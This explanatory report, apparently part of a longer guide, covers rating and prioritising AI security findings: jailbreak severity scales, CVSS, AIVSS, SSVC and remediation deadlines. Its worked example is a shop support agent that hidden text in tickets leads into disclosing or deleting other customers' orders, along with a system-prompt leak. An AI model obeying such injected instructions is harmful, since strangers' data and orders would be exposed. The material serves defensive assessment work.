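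Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June when the government lifted the order, argues that the jailbreak was minor. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees, though Techzine admits knowing little about the details. If Anthropic is right, the government shut down a product over something attackers could already do with other tools.

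### Anthropic's four criteria

In the same post, Anthropic proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A fuller draft followed, and the table combines the two versions.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts in hacking |
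| Breadth: how many offensive tasks it works for | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how little work turns it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The first two criteria concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps someone already skilled at hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at prompting language models.

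Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level on its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels are CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, the developer has no quick way to block it, or it is much more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

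The first post also distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unblock. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets only these requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually considers it low to moderate in severity. A universal jailbreak unblocks a range of dangerous behaviours. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

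### A baseline that moves

The capability gain of a jailbreak depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A CJS level therefore needs a date, just as a CVSS score needs a version number.

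This makes sense for deciding what to fix, since blocking one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But as more companies release capable models with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the remaining models get lower ratings, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous. The scale measures what one jailbreak adds, so a government that wants to know the total danger would also need to track the baseline.

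Discoverability changes too. A secret jailbreak scores 0 on this criterion and gets the full score once someone posts it online. The developer should rescore it then, although attackers may already be using it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's draft and a rival formula

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a very similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors score capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3 each. The first two scores make up severity, the other two make up likelihood, and the combined rating runs from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

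Some of the Forum's definitions are more specific than Anthropic's. Scope gets a 3 only if the jailbreak works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Capability gain gets a 3 if the jailbroken model is about as capable as it would be with no safeguards, and a 0 if the attacker could do as well with existing tools. A model that helps flood a website with traffic, for example, adds little because criminals already sell that service. A weak model stripped of all its safeguards would fit the definitions of both a 3 and a 0, but the Forum's emphasis on existing tools suggests a 0.

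Capability gain also limits how much the other three scores can change the final rating. Without this limit, adding the four scores would give a jailbreak with a small gain too high a rating just because it is easy to use and already public.

A formula already in use takes a different approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where V is the share of tested vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of harmful subjects for which the technique works, and F the average quality of the output. 0DIN uses the framework to triage the hundreds of reports its bounty programme receives each month. In its worked example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an output quality of 80% scores 6.95.

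The formula has no term for capability gain. Suppose another jailbreak works perfectly on every subject but affects only one model from one vendor, and that model is the best in the world at hacking. The jailbreak scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 6.65, which is lower than the score of the jailbreak in the example. That ranking is useful to someone looking for weaknesses shared across the industry, but governments worried about the most capable model need Anthropic's first criterion.

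### Objections to the jailbreak scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that the four criteria ignore where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Microsoft similarly thinks an incident's severity should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not on the technique alone.

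Part of the answer is that Anthropic wants developers and governments to be able to discuss a jailbreak in consistent terms, and neither can know about every application built on a model. The owner of each application has to add that context. Resilient Cyber accepts this but expects that most owners won't do it, as happened with CVSS. That seems likely, and it is a reason to keep a jailbreak rating out of an application's list of findings until someone has checked what the jailbreak lets users do in that application.

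The other objection is that the companies drafting the scale will have their own models rated on it. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, the jailbreak that took Anthropic's product off the market would probably have been rated CJS-0 under Anthropic's own criteria, because weaker models could do what the jailbroken model did. That doesn't make the criterion wrong, but it gives Anthropic an interest in how others apply it. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with wider membership to own the scale, and suggests OWASP's AIVSS project as the best fit. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of AIVSS. The project also has members from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

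Anthropic and the Forum have both asked for outside comments, which helps with the wording, but having outsiders check individual ratings would be a better protection. Capability gain is well suited to this because a tester can give the same task to other models and compare the results. But the tester needs to know about the jailbreak, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need better channels for reporting what they find. It cites research that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

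Both drafts cover only hacking. A jailbreak that produces racist abuse or instructions for a biological weapon needs a separate assessment.

### Comparing the verdicts

| Method | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | High | Medium |
| AIVSS | Critical | Medium or High, depending on which factors count |
| Microsoft's table | Critical | Not in scope |
| Anthropic's jailbreak scale | Not a cyber jailbreak | Not in scope |

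The methods largely agree on Finding A. Only the jailbreak scale differs, because the hidden instructions let the attacker see other people's orders but give no new ability to hack.

They disagree about Finding B. Microsoft excludes prompt extraction whatever the prompt contains. Anthropic does not try to prevent it and publishes its own system prompts. CVSS and AIVSS have no such exclusion, so they produce a score once the assessor decides that the prompt is at all confidential.

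The vendors' position makes sense for a product that stays secure when its prompt leaks. The shop's agent does not meet that condition, because a leaked prompt makes Finding A easier to exploit. The shop should keep Finding B open until the order tools check ownership themselves. After that, it could reasonably adopt Microsoft's rule, as long as nobody puts a password or key in the prompt.

### Which method suits whom

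An outcome table suits a company that receives many reports about many products, because staff can apply it quickly and explain the result to the person who reported the flaw. It also suits a small team like the shop's, which has few findings and knows what each one can do. The team can use the OWASP AI Exchange's four features to rank findings with the same rating.

CVSS is the better choice when other organisations will use the score. A software supplier that publishes a vulnerability, for example, needs a vector that customers can read and adapt to their own systems. AIVSS may help an organisation that runs many different agents and wants to see how their designs change the score for the same flaw, as long as it records the factor values.

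The jailbreak scale is for model developers and the governments that deal with them. The shop can't fix a jailbreak in a model it rents, but it can ask its supplier for the rating and check whether customers could use the support agent for the same purpose.

Researchers should read the recipient's rules before reporting a flaw. Microsoft treats a leaked system prompt as out of scope, while a system prompt leak in OpsTree's REMS received a public vulnerability record.

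## Judging the chance of a real attack and setting a deadline

A severity rating doesn't measure how likely someone is to attack the shop's agent this year. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will try Finding A within a year, and that the attacker would file 50 tickets. At the measured success rate of 6% per ticket, there is about a 95% chance that at least one would work, so the yearly likelihood is 20% × 95%, or about 19%. Halving the success rate to 3% would only lower the likelihood to 16%, while halving the chance that anyone tries would lower it to just under 10%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the 20% estimate, which no test of the agent can measure.

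### Evidence that someone will try

The best evidence that a flaw will be attacked is that attackers are already using it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Before adding a flaw, CISA (2026) requires evidence of exploitation, clear guidance on mitigation and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the public record. Finding A exists only in the shop's own agent and has no CVE number, so CISA could not list it even if customers were exploiting it.

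The shop has to look in its own records instead. It can search old tickets for hidden text and the tool log for orders the agent opened while handling another customer's ticket. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the logs go back far enough and record which customer filed each ticket.

Even for published flaws, absence from CISA's catalogue is weak evidence of safety. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's broader list gained 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of them against vulnerable machines it runs as bait, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61.

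A public exploit makes an attack easier, but attackers don't use most of the flaws that have one. VulnCheck (2026) counted public exploits for more than 10,000 of the just under 50,000 flaws numbered in 2025, but attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December. Even if all the flaws they used had public exploits, that is at most 5% of the flaws that had one. Much of the recent exploit code is AI-generated and doesn't work. The difference between a published exploit and a real attack matters less for prompt injection, because an attacker can adapt a published example by rewriting a few sentences. The default threat multiplier in AIVSS reflects this.

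Exposure determines how many people could try an attack, and any of the shop's customers could. The chance of an attack also depends on what an attacker would gain. Finding A reveals strangers' addresses and purchases, which would help a fraudster pose as the shop. Deleting orders would mainly appeal to a vandal or a rival. If the shop gave the agent a refund tool, the flaw would also attract people who want money. Garrity describes attackers who broke into LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The shop's order tools wouldn't let them do either, so those attackers have less reason to target them.

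### Base rates and what they leave out

Garrity also gives the figure people quote most often, that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. This is the 495 newly exploited flaws divided by the number published in the same six months, which must have been about 35,000. But many of the 495 were published earlier, and attackers may yet exploit some of the 35,000. The 1.4% therefore compares the rate of new exploitation with the rate of publication, and is only a rough guide to the chance that attackers will ever use a given flaw.

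The ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023. It has fallen since then because the number of published flaws has grown faster than the number exploited. In the first half of 2026, published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited ones rose 10%. Owners of vulnerable software are no safer, since attackers are exploiting more flaws than before.

Attackers who use a flaw often do so quickly. About 23% of the 495 exploited flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, and the median delay was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. A 60-day deadline would therefore come too late for a large share of these flaws.

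None of these rates applies directly to Finding A. The published flaws are mostly in products that many organisations install, so one exploit can work against thousands of targets, whereas an attack on the shop's agent works only on the shop. On the other hand, a given attacker never encounters most of the software with published flaws, while every customer who files a ticket uses the vulnerable agent. A cautious team might start from a few percent a year and raise the estimate for easy access and valuable data, but it should record the figure as a judgement.

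### What EPSS predicts

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) improves on a single base rate for published flaws by estimating the probability that attackers will exploit a particular flaw anywhere in the world within the next 30 days. Its statistical model is trained on past attacks and uses information such as the vendor, the type and age of the flaw, and whether exploit code is public. FIRST, which also owns CVSS, runs EPSS and recalculates the scores every day as this information changes.

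A score of 0.02 means a 2% chance of an attack on at least one user of the product within 30 days. If that chance stayed constant, it would amount to about 22% over a year. The chance for any one company is usually much lower.

EPSS has no score for Finding A because it covers only flaws with CVE numbers. Feeding the finding into the model wouldn't give the shop a useful estimate because the model is trained on attacks that sensors at many organisations have detected, and no outside sensor monitors the shop's tickets. The shop also can't substitute the score of a published prompt injection flaw, since that score partly reflects how many companies run the affected product.

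A missing EPSS score does not mean a low probability of exploitation. A company that sorts its repair list by EPSS and treats blanks as zero will put every flaw in its own applications last. The shop can still use EPSS for the software around its agent, such as the web server and the database.

### What the incident record shows about prompt injection

OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications is ranked mostly by practitioners' votes, so it doesn't give a likelihood for the whole class of attack. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one-quarter. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI, then built classifiers to sort the 6,639 records with enough detail.

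Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this gap to teams' hard work against injection and calls it a "defense effect". The incident count would be just as low if nobody had attacked, so it can't show that the defences work, although Invicti takes it as a sign that they do.

The defence effect is also hard to reconcile with the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, in which adaptive attackers got past most of the 12 defences tested. Defences may still stop casual attackers, which could keep the count low if most attackers are casual. But the low count would then depend as much on attackers' lack of skill as on defenders' work.

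Under-reporting is a more convincing explanation. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that other people install. If a customer exploited Finding A, the shop would repair its own agent and have no product flaw to report. Assessors probably also record some cases under other categories, since the Common Weakness Enumeration directs them to other entries for some indirect injections. OWASP's classifiers could likewise have counted a data-leaking injection as sensitive information disclosure, which ranked second.

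Practitioners may also overrate the threat. They see many demonstrations of prompt injection, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) lists some sponsors that sell protection for AI systems. The vote was a poor guide to frequency in at least one other case, since practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom although it was near the top in the incident record. However, a practitioner may reasonably rank a rare attack first if it could do great damage.

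Companies could help settle the question by pooling counts of attempted injections, both blocked and successful. Many blocked attempts would support OWASP's explanation, many unpublished successes would point to under-reporting, and few attempts would suggest practitioners are too worried. Until such counts exist, the shop should not raise its estimate because injection ranks first, or lower it because public incidents are rare.

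### A matrix of likelihood and impact

The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, which predates LLM applications, turns such judgements into a rating. The assessor scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9 and averages them. An average below 3 is Low, from 3 to below 6 is Medium, and 6 or more is High. These are the shop's answers for Finding A.

| Likelihood factor | Shop's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
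| Attackers' skill | Some technical skill | 3 |
| Motive | Possible reward | 4 |
| Opportunity | Some access needed | 7 |
| Size of the group | Signed-in users | 6 |
| Ease of discovery | Easy | 7 |
| Ease of exploitation | Easy | 5 |
| Awareness of the flaw | Obvious | 6 |
| Detection | Logged but not reviewed | 8 |

The likelihood scores average 5.75, or Medium. The assessor rates impact in the same way, giving confidentiality a 9, because the shop's tools can disclose every order, and integrity and availability a 7 each. Accountability also gets a 7, because a customer can register under a false name. The impact scores average 7.5, or High. In OWASP's matrix, Medium likelihood and High impact give a High risk.

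The rating is sensitive to the assessor's choices. If the assessor decides that tools for generating injections make exploitation automatic, the score for ease of exploit rises from 5 to 9, the average likelihood becomes 6.25, and the risk is Critical. OWASP also recommends using business impact instead of technical impact where the company has good information. If the shop expected a minor loss of profit (3), some lost goodwill (5), a clear breach of the rules (5) and harm to the privacy of thousands of people (7), the average impact would be 5.0 and, at the original likelihood, the overall risk would be Medium.

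Averaging also weakens factors that should be decisive. If attackers had almost nothing to gain, the motive score would fall to 1, but the average would still be 5.4, even though a flaw that nobody wants to exploit is unlikely to cause an incident, however easy it is to find. The measured success rate also has little influence, because an assessor could rate exploitation as easy whether attacks succeed 6% or 60% of the time.

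### A score that includes measured success

Promptfoo, a tool for testing LLM applications, puts the success rate directly into its formula. Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring* adds four parts:

score = I + (1.5 + 2.5r) + H(0.8 + 0.2r) + C

Here, r is the attack success rate, and I is the impact, from 1 for minor issues to 4 for critical ones. H is 1.5 if a person can easily carry out the attack by hand, and less if it takes skill or tools. C is 0.1 + 0.4r for easy attacks and 0 for others. If no attempt succeeds, the second part is 0. The score runs from 0 to 10 and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

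For an easy attack with at least one success, the formula simplifies to I + 2.8 + 3.2r. Promptfoo lists data exfiltration as a critical impact, which has a value of 4, so Finding A would score 4 + 2.8 + 3.2 × 0.06, or 6.99, which rounds to 7.0 and falls just inside the High band. But Promptfoo also lists prompt injection with an impact of 3, and uses that value in a worked example of exfiltration through injection. With an impact of 3, Finding A scores 6.0 (Medium).

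That choice could reverse the order of the shop's findings. If the team gives Finding B an impact of 2, its 60% success rate brings its score to 6.7. Finding B, a leaked prompt with no passwords, would then rank above an attack that can delete customers' orders.

The score also depends on how the testers count. If the shop's best ticket worked in nine runs out of ten, using that rate instead of the average over all tickets would raise Finding A from 7.0 to 9.7. Going from no successes to one also adds at least 1.5 points, so a team that stops after 100 failures will report a much lower score than a team that keeps testing the same agent and finds one success in 1,000 attempts.

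Promptfoo describes the result as combining severity and likelihood, but the formula has no term for how likely anyone is to attempt the attack. Finding A would get the same score even in a tool that only three employees can use. The score is useful for comparing how easily attacks work on similar applications, but the team has to judge exposure and motive separately.

### A decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. The assessor answers a few questions, each with a small set of permitted answers, and follows the tree to an action. Organisations can use different trees, because a company that installs software has different choices from the company that wrote it.

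CISA publishes its answers for many recorded flaws. Its entry for the prompt leak in OpsTree's REMS, which closely resembles Finding B, lists exploitation as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept exists but no attack is known. CISA rates the flaw as not automatable and its technical impact as partial. It does not explain these answers in the entry, but it may have rated the flaw as not automatable because an attacker needs an account and has to write text that suits the product.

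In June 2026, CISA used three such questions and one about exposure to set deadlines for US federal civilian agencies. Its *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding operational directive, which those agencies must obey. The deadline depends on whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for every combination of answers.

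| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Technical impact | Not in KEV | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
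| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

In the forensic check, the agency looks for signs that an attacker has already broken in. The leak must be fixed within 60 days if REMS runs on a publicly exposed system, but the fix can wait for the next major upgrade if the system is internal.

CISA (2026) says the directive harmonises and improves two earlier ones, from 2019 and 2021. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), the 2021 directive gave agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months to fix older ones, whatever system they affected. The new directive lets agencies postpone low-risk repairs and moves some other repairs forward, before any attack is known. Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines on 7 December 2026.

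### Finding A in the tree

Finding A is not listed in KEV because it has no CVE number. It does count as exposed, since CERT/CC's definition covers systems that untrusted people can reach over the internet, and the shop has no reason to trust everyone with a customer account.

The shop answers yes to whether an attacker could automate the exploit, though this is debatable. CISA's answer for REMS suggests no, but a script could file hostile tickets until one worked, so a low success rate would only delay the attacker. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, tells providers to assume that an attacker can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. The shop has no such evidence.

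CERT/CC rates a flaw's technical impact as partial if the flaw gives limited control, exposes limited information, or offers only a low random chance of total control. Each success in the shop's test affected a single order, which supports a partial rating. The High impacts in the CVSS vector don't establish a total rating, because they reflect what the tools' account could reach, and nobody has shown that one ticket can reach all of it. The testers can check this on their copy of the system by submitting a ticket that asks for every order.

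With these answers, Finding A has a deadline of 14 days. If one ticket could expose the whole database, the deadline would be 3 days. If the assessor followed CISA's answer on automation and still rated the impact as partial, it would be 60 days. Like the scoring formulas, SSVC gives different results when assessors disagree, but the disagreement is easier to see because each answer is a plain statement that someone can check.

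The tree also gives Finding B 14 days if the team applies the same reasoning about automation. With only two possible answers, the tree cannot distinguish a leaked prompt from leaked customer data when both count as partial. The shop could fix this by building its own tree with a question about whether the attack harms customers. It should also replace the KEV question, whose answer will always be no, with one about its own logs. If the logs showed a real attack on Finding A, the deadline would fall from 14 days to 3.

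### Whether the federal deadlines are realistic

CISA's deadlines work only if most flaws can wait. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1% of flaws needed repair within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who formerly ran the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Past performance supports his doubt, as organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, and the median time for a full repair was 43 days.

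Agencies will also have to answer many of the SSVC questions themselves. In June, *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* (Garrity, VulnCheck) reported that CISA had provided SSVC answers for 45.8% of recorded flaws. VulnCheck sells such answers, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap.

The directive assumes a patch exists, which is a problem for LLM applications. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch. It also warns that people may mistake the timetable for a standard that every organisation should follow. No patch makes a model immune to prompt injection, so a deadline for Finding A only makes sense if it applies to a change in the surrounding system.

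### Setting the shop's deadline

| Method | Result for Finding A | Suggested deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Risk Rating | High | None |
| Promptfoo | 7.0 (High) | One to two weeks |
| SSVC tree in BOD 26-04 | No score | 14 days |

Promptfoo suggests fixing Critical findings within 24 to 48 hours and Medium ones within 30 to 90 days. A company can set deadlines like these for any set of severity bands, but it should do so before it has findings to rate. Otherwise the people who have to fix a finding may argue about its score to change the deadline.

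A rough calculation can show whether a deadline is sensible. Suppose a successful attack would cost the shop $500,000. If the yearly likelihood of 19% is spread evenly over the year, the chance of a successful attack is about 0.8% in 14 days and 3.4% in 60 days. The expected loss is about $4,000 over 14 days and $17,000 over 60, so it is worth paying up to about $13,000 to finish 46 days earlier. This result depends on the guess that a serious attempt occurs in 20% of years. The team can repeat the calculation with 5% and 50% to see whether its decision would change.

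The shop sets a 14-day deadline for adding an ownership check to the order tools. The period starts when the team confirms the finding, so a long debate about the score doesn't delay the repair. The record names one person responsible for the work. If someone publishes the attack or the logs show an attempt, the team shortens the deadline at once.

### Restricting the agent in the meantime

The shop could reduce the risk during the 14 days by switching off the tools that change and delete orders, which takes minutes. That would prevent the worst damage, but 8 of the 12 successes in the test were disclosures, which need only read access. It would be safer to disconnect all the order tools and have employees answer questions about orders until the ownership check is ready. If that is too expensive, an employee could approve each lookup, provided the employee sees whose order the agent is trying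 to open and who filed the ticket.

A restriction can also change the deadline. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the federal deadlines shift when the facts change, for example when an agency takes a system off the internet. Similarly, FedRAMP does not require a full repair once a cloud provider has reduced a flaw so that attackers can no longer automate attacks on it or reach it from the internet. With the order tools disconnected, the shop could reasonably allow more than 14 days for the ownership check.

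A temporary restriction can become permanent through neglect, or someone might remove it to deal with a busy week. The shop should give it an end date, test that it stops the recorded attack, and require the security team's agreement before anyone reconnects the tools.

### Accepting the risk

When a repair costs more than it is worth, an owner can accept the risk, which means knowingly leaving the flaw in place. The person who signs the acceptance should have authority over the budget and answer for the loss if the attack happens. It should not be a developer who is behind schedule or a tester whose only role was to find the flaw.

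The signed record should describe the finding and the baseline, the likelihood and impact the signer relied on, any restrictions in force, and the reason for not fixing the flaw. It also needs an expiry date and a list of events that would reopen the decision early, such as a new tool, a change of model or evidence of an attack. Without these, the shop could still rely on the decision two years later, when the agent has gained the ability to issue refunds.

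Finding B is a good candidate for acceptance once the order tools check ownership. The signer could accept for six months the risk that customers can read the prompt, on condition that nobody adds a password, a key or private business information to it.

Accepting Finding A would be much harder to justify, because the shop would save the cost of the repair while most of the harm would fall on customers who never agreed to the risk. Privacy law may also require the shop to protect their data even if a manager accepts the risk. If the team can't finish the ownership check within 14 days, the manager should sign an extension only if the order tools stay disconnected.

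## Checking that scores are consistent

The shop's 14-day deadline depends on judgements that another assessor might have made differently. A team can test a scoring method by checking whether people who score the same finding separately reach the same result, and whether findings that differ in importance get different scores. The method needs to pass both tests, because if everyone rated every finding High, they would agree perfectly but the ratings would not help the team decide what to fix first.

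### Agreement between people

Experienced CVSS users often disagree. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 of them to score four flaws each with version 3.1. One was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker plant code in a web page that runs when someone views the page. When asked whether this attack needs user interaction, 58% said yes and 42% said no. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on whether a flaw's harm extends to other systems, for all five flaws where the researchers examined that question. Agreement on both questions was close to what random answers would produce.

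Participants' own ratings also changed over time. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 were in a different severity band.

In the survey, 57% of participants said the availability metric covers data, as the shop did for Finding A, although FIRST's guidance excludes it. Participants also rated a server that reveals which software version it runs. Like a leaked prompt, this helps an attacker prepare but does no damage by itself. Most participants rated it Medium, while 9% scored it zero.

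Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the documentation while scoring were more accurate, though this may be because they were more careful. About 30% of all scorers had never read the documentation.

FIRST has since changed both disputed metrics. The passive interaction value in version 4.0 should settle the scripting question, but assessors can still disagree about where the vulnerable system ends.

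A raw percentage can make agreement look better than it is. If two people each rated 90% of findings High and the rest Medium, choosing at random, they would still agree on 82% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D₀/Dₑ

Here D₀ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) suggests a minimum of 0.67, 0.70 or 0.80, depending on how serious the consequences are. Of 55 published evaluations of AI agents in Caban's survey, 26 reported no chance-corrected figure.

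AIVSS has been tested this way at least once. Aviv and colleagues had eight people from universities and industry rate 25 of their 48 payment threats. Everyone rated the same five threats, plus one of two batches of ten. The raters chose values for the CVSS metrics and the agent factors, and the researchers calculated the scores. Pairs of raters put a threat in the same band 92% of the time, and alpha was 0.80.

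That is encouraging, but the 95% interval for alpha runs from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true value could be below all three of Caban's minimums. The raters also had two practice examples and extra rules for difficult factors such as non-determinism. The test used the older version 0.5. It also assumed no mitigation, so it provides no evidence of agreement on the mitigation factor.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and Microsoft's Exploitability Index agreed no better than chance on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. The likely reason, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), is that the methods assess different things. A team should therefore measure agreement among people who use the same method, and should not expect a CVSS score to match an SSVC deadline.

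### Whether scores separate findings

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (December 2024) tested how well four scoring methods distinguish attacks on language models. They chose eight attacks of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning, and favoured attacks from recent research or practical demonstrations. They scored all 56 with CVSS, the OWASP Risk Rating, SSVC and DREAD, which averages five ratings such as damage and reproducibility.

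Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) scored each factor. The researchers averaged the models' scores and reviewed the reasoning.

The scores varied little. The CVSS attack vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 47 fell into SSVC's most urgent category. DREAD's damage ratings were nearly all 7, 8 or 9. The median CVSS score was 6.9 for prompt injections and 7.5 for both evasion attacks (small changes to the input that mislead the model) and poisoning attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing methods are inadequate for such attacks.

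The study shows that some metrics are useless for ranking these attacks because they have the same value for nearly every attack. It is weaker evidence against the methods as a whole. The models scored attack techniques in general, not findings in particular applications, so the study left out the tools and permissions that account for much of the difference between real findings. The study also had no independent measure of each attack's importance, and some of the attacks may deserve similar scores.

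The scoring had problems. Averaging the three models' scores removes some of the variation the study was meant to measure. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores, the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed three values. The CVSS scores for three of the jailbreaks also don't match their vectors. The version 3.1 formula gives 5.8, 5.8 and 3.7, but the study lists 7.2, 7.2 and 5.4. With the correct scores, that group of eight jailbreaks ranges from 3.7 to 8.2 instead of 5.4 to 8.2, so the mistakes made CVSS seem worse at distinguishing between attacks than it was.

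The researchers tested their approach on nine published flaws. The models' CVSS vectors matched the official ones for seven flaws, but their SSVC answers matched completely for only one. The official CVSS vectors may have been in the models' training data.

In a later comparison, *SkillVetBench* found that add-on skills that expose data averaged 1.8 in CVSS, and skills with supply chain risks averaged 2.3. Both averages are Low, but both groups rated as suspicious on the benchmark's own agent-specific score, because the danger lay in the skills' plain-language instructions. The comparison doesn't show which score is closer to the real danger.

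A better test would compare findings whose order of importance is beyond dispute. The shop could score Finding A twice, once for the real agent and once for an agent that can only read orders. The finding is clearly worse with the real agent, and its CVSS score is 8.7, compared with 7.1 for the read-only agent. But Microsoft's table rates both Critical, because either agent exposes other customers' data.

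### Language models as scorers

Scoring takes time, and many teams will want a language model to do it. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested six models on the written descriptions of more than 31,000 published flaws. The models chose a value for each of the eight base metrics in CVSS version 3.1, and the researchers compared these choices with the published vectors. GPT-5 did best overall. The last column shows the accuracy of always choosing the most common value.

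| Metric | GPT-5 | Most common value |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Attack vector | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Attack complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |
| Privileges required | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% |

The 84.7% accuracy for attack complexity is less than a percentage point better than answering Low every time. Errors also accumulate across the eight metrics in a vector. If they were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right for only about 15% of flaws. Errors on related metrics probably occur together, so the true share may be higher.

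The six models often scored the same flaws incorrectly. All six chose the wrong availability impact for 28.7% of the flaws, and combining their answers raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5%. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that a score is right.

Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute the shared errors mainly to missing context. If a description omits what rights the attacker needs or how owners usually configure the product, the model has to guess. Part of their evidence is GPT-4o's explanation of its own mistakes, which may not reflect the real cause. Longer descriptions didn't improve the scores. Adding the flaw's CVE number did, but only because the models could then recall the published vector.

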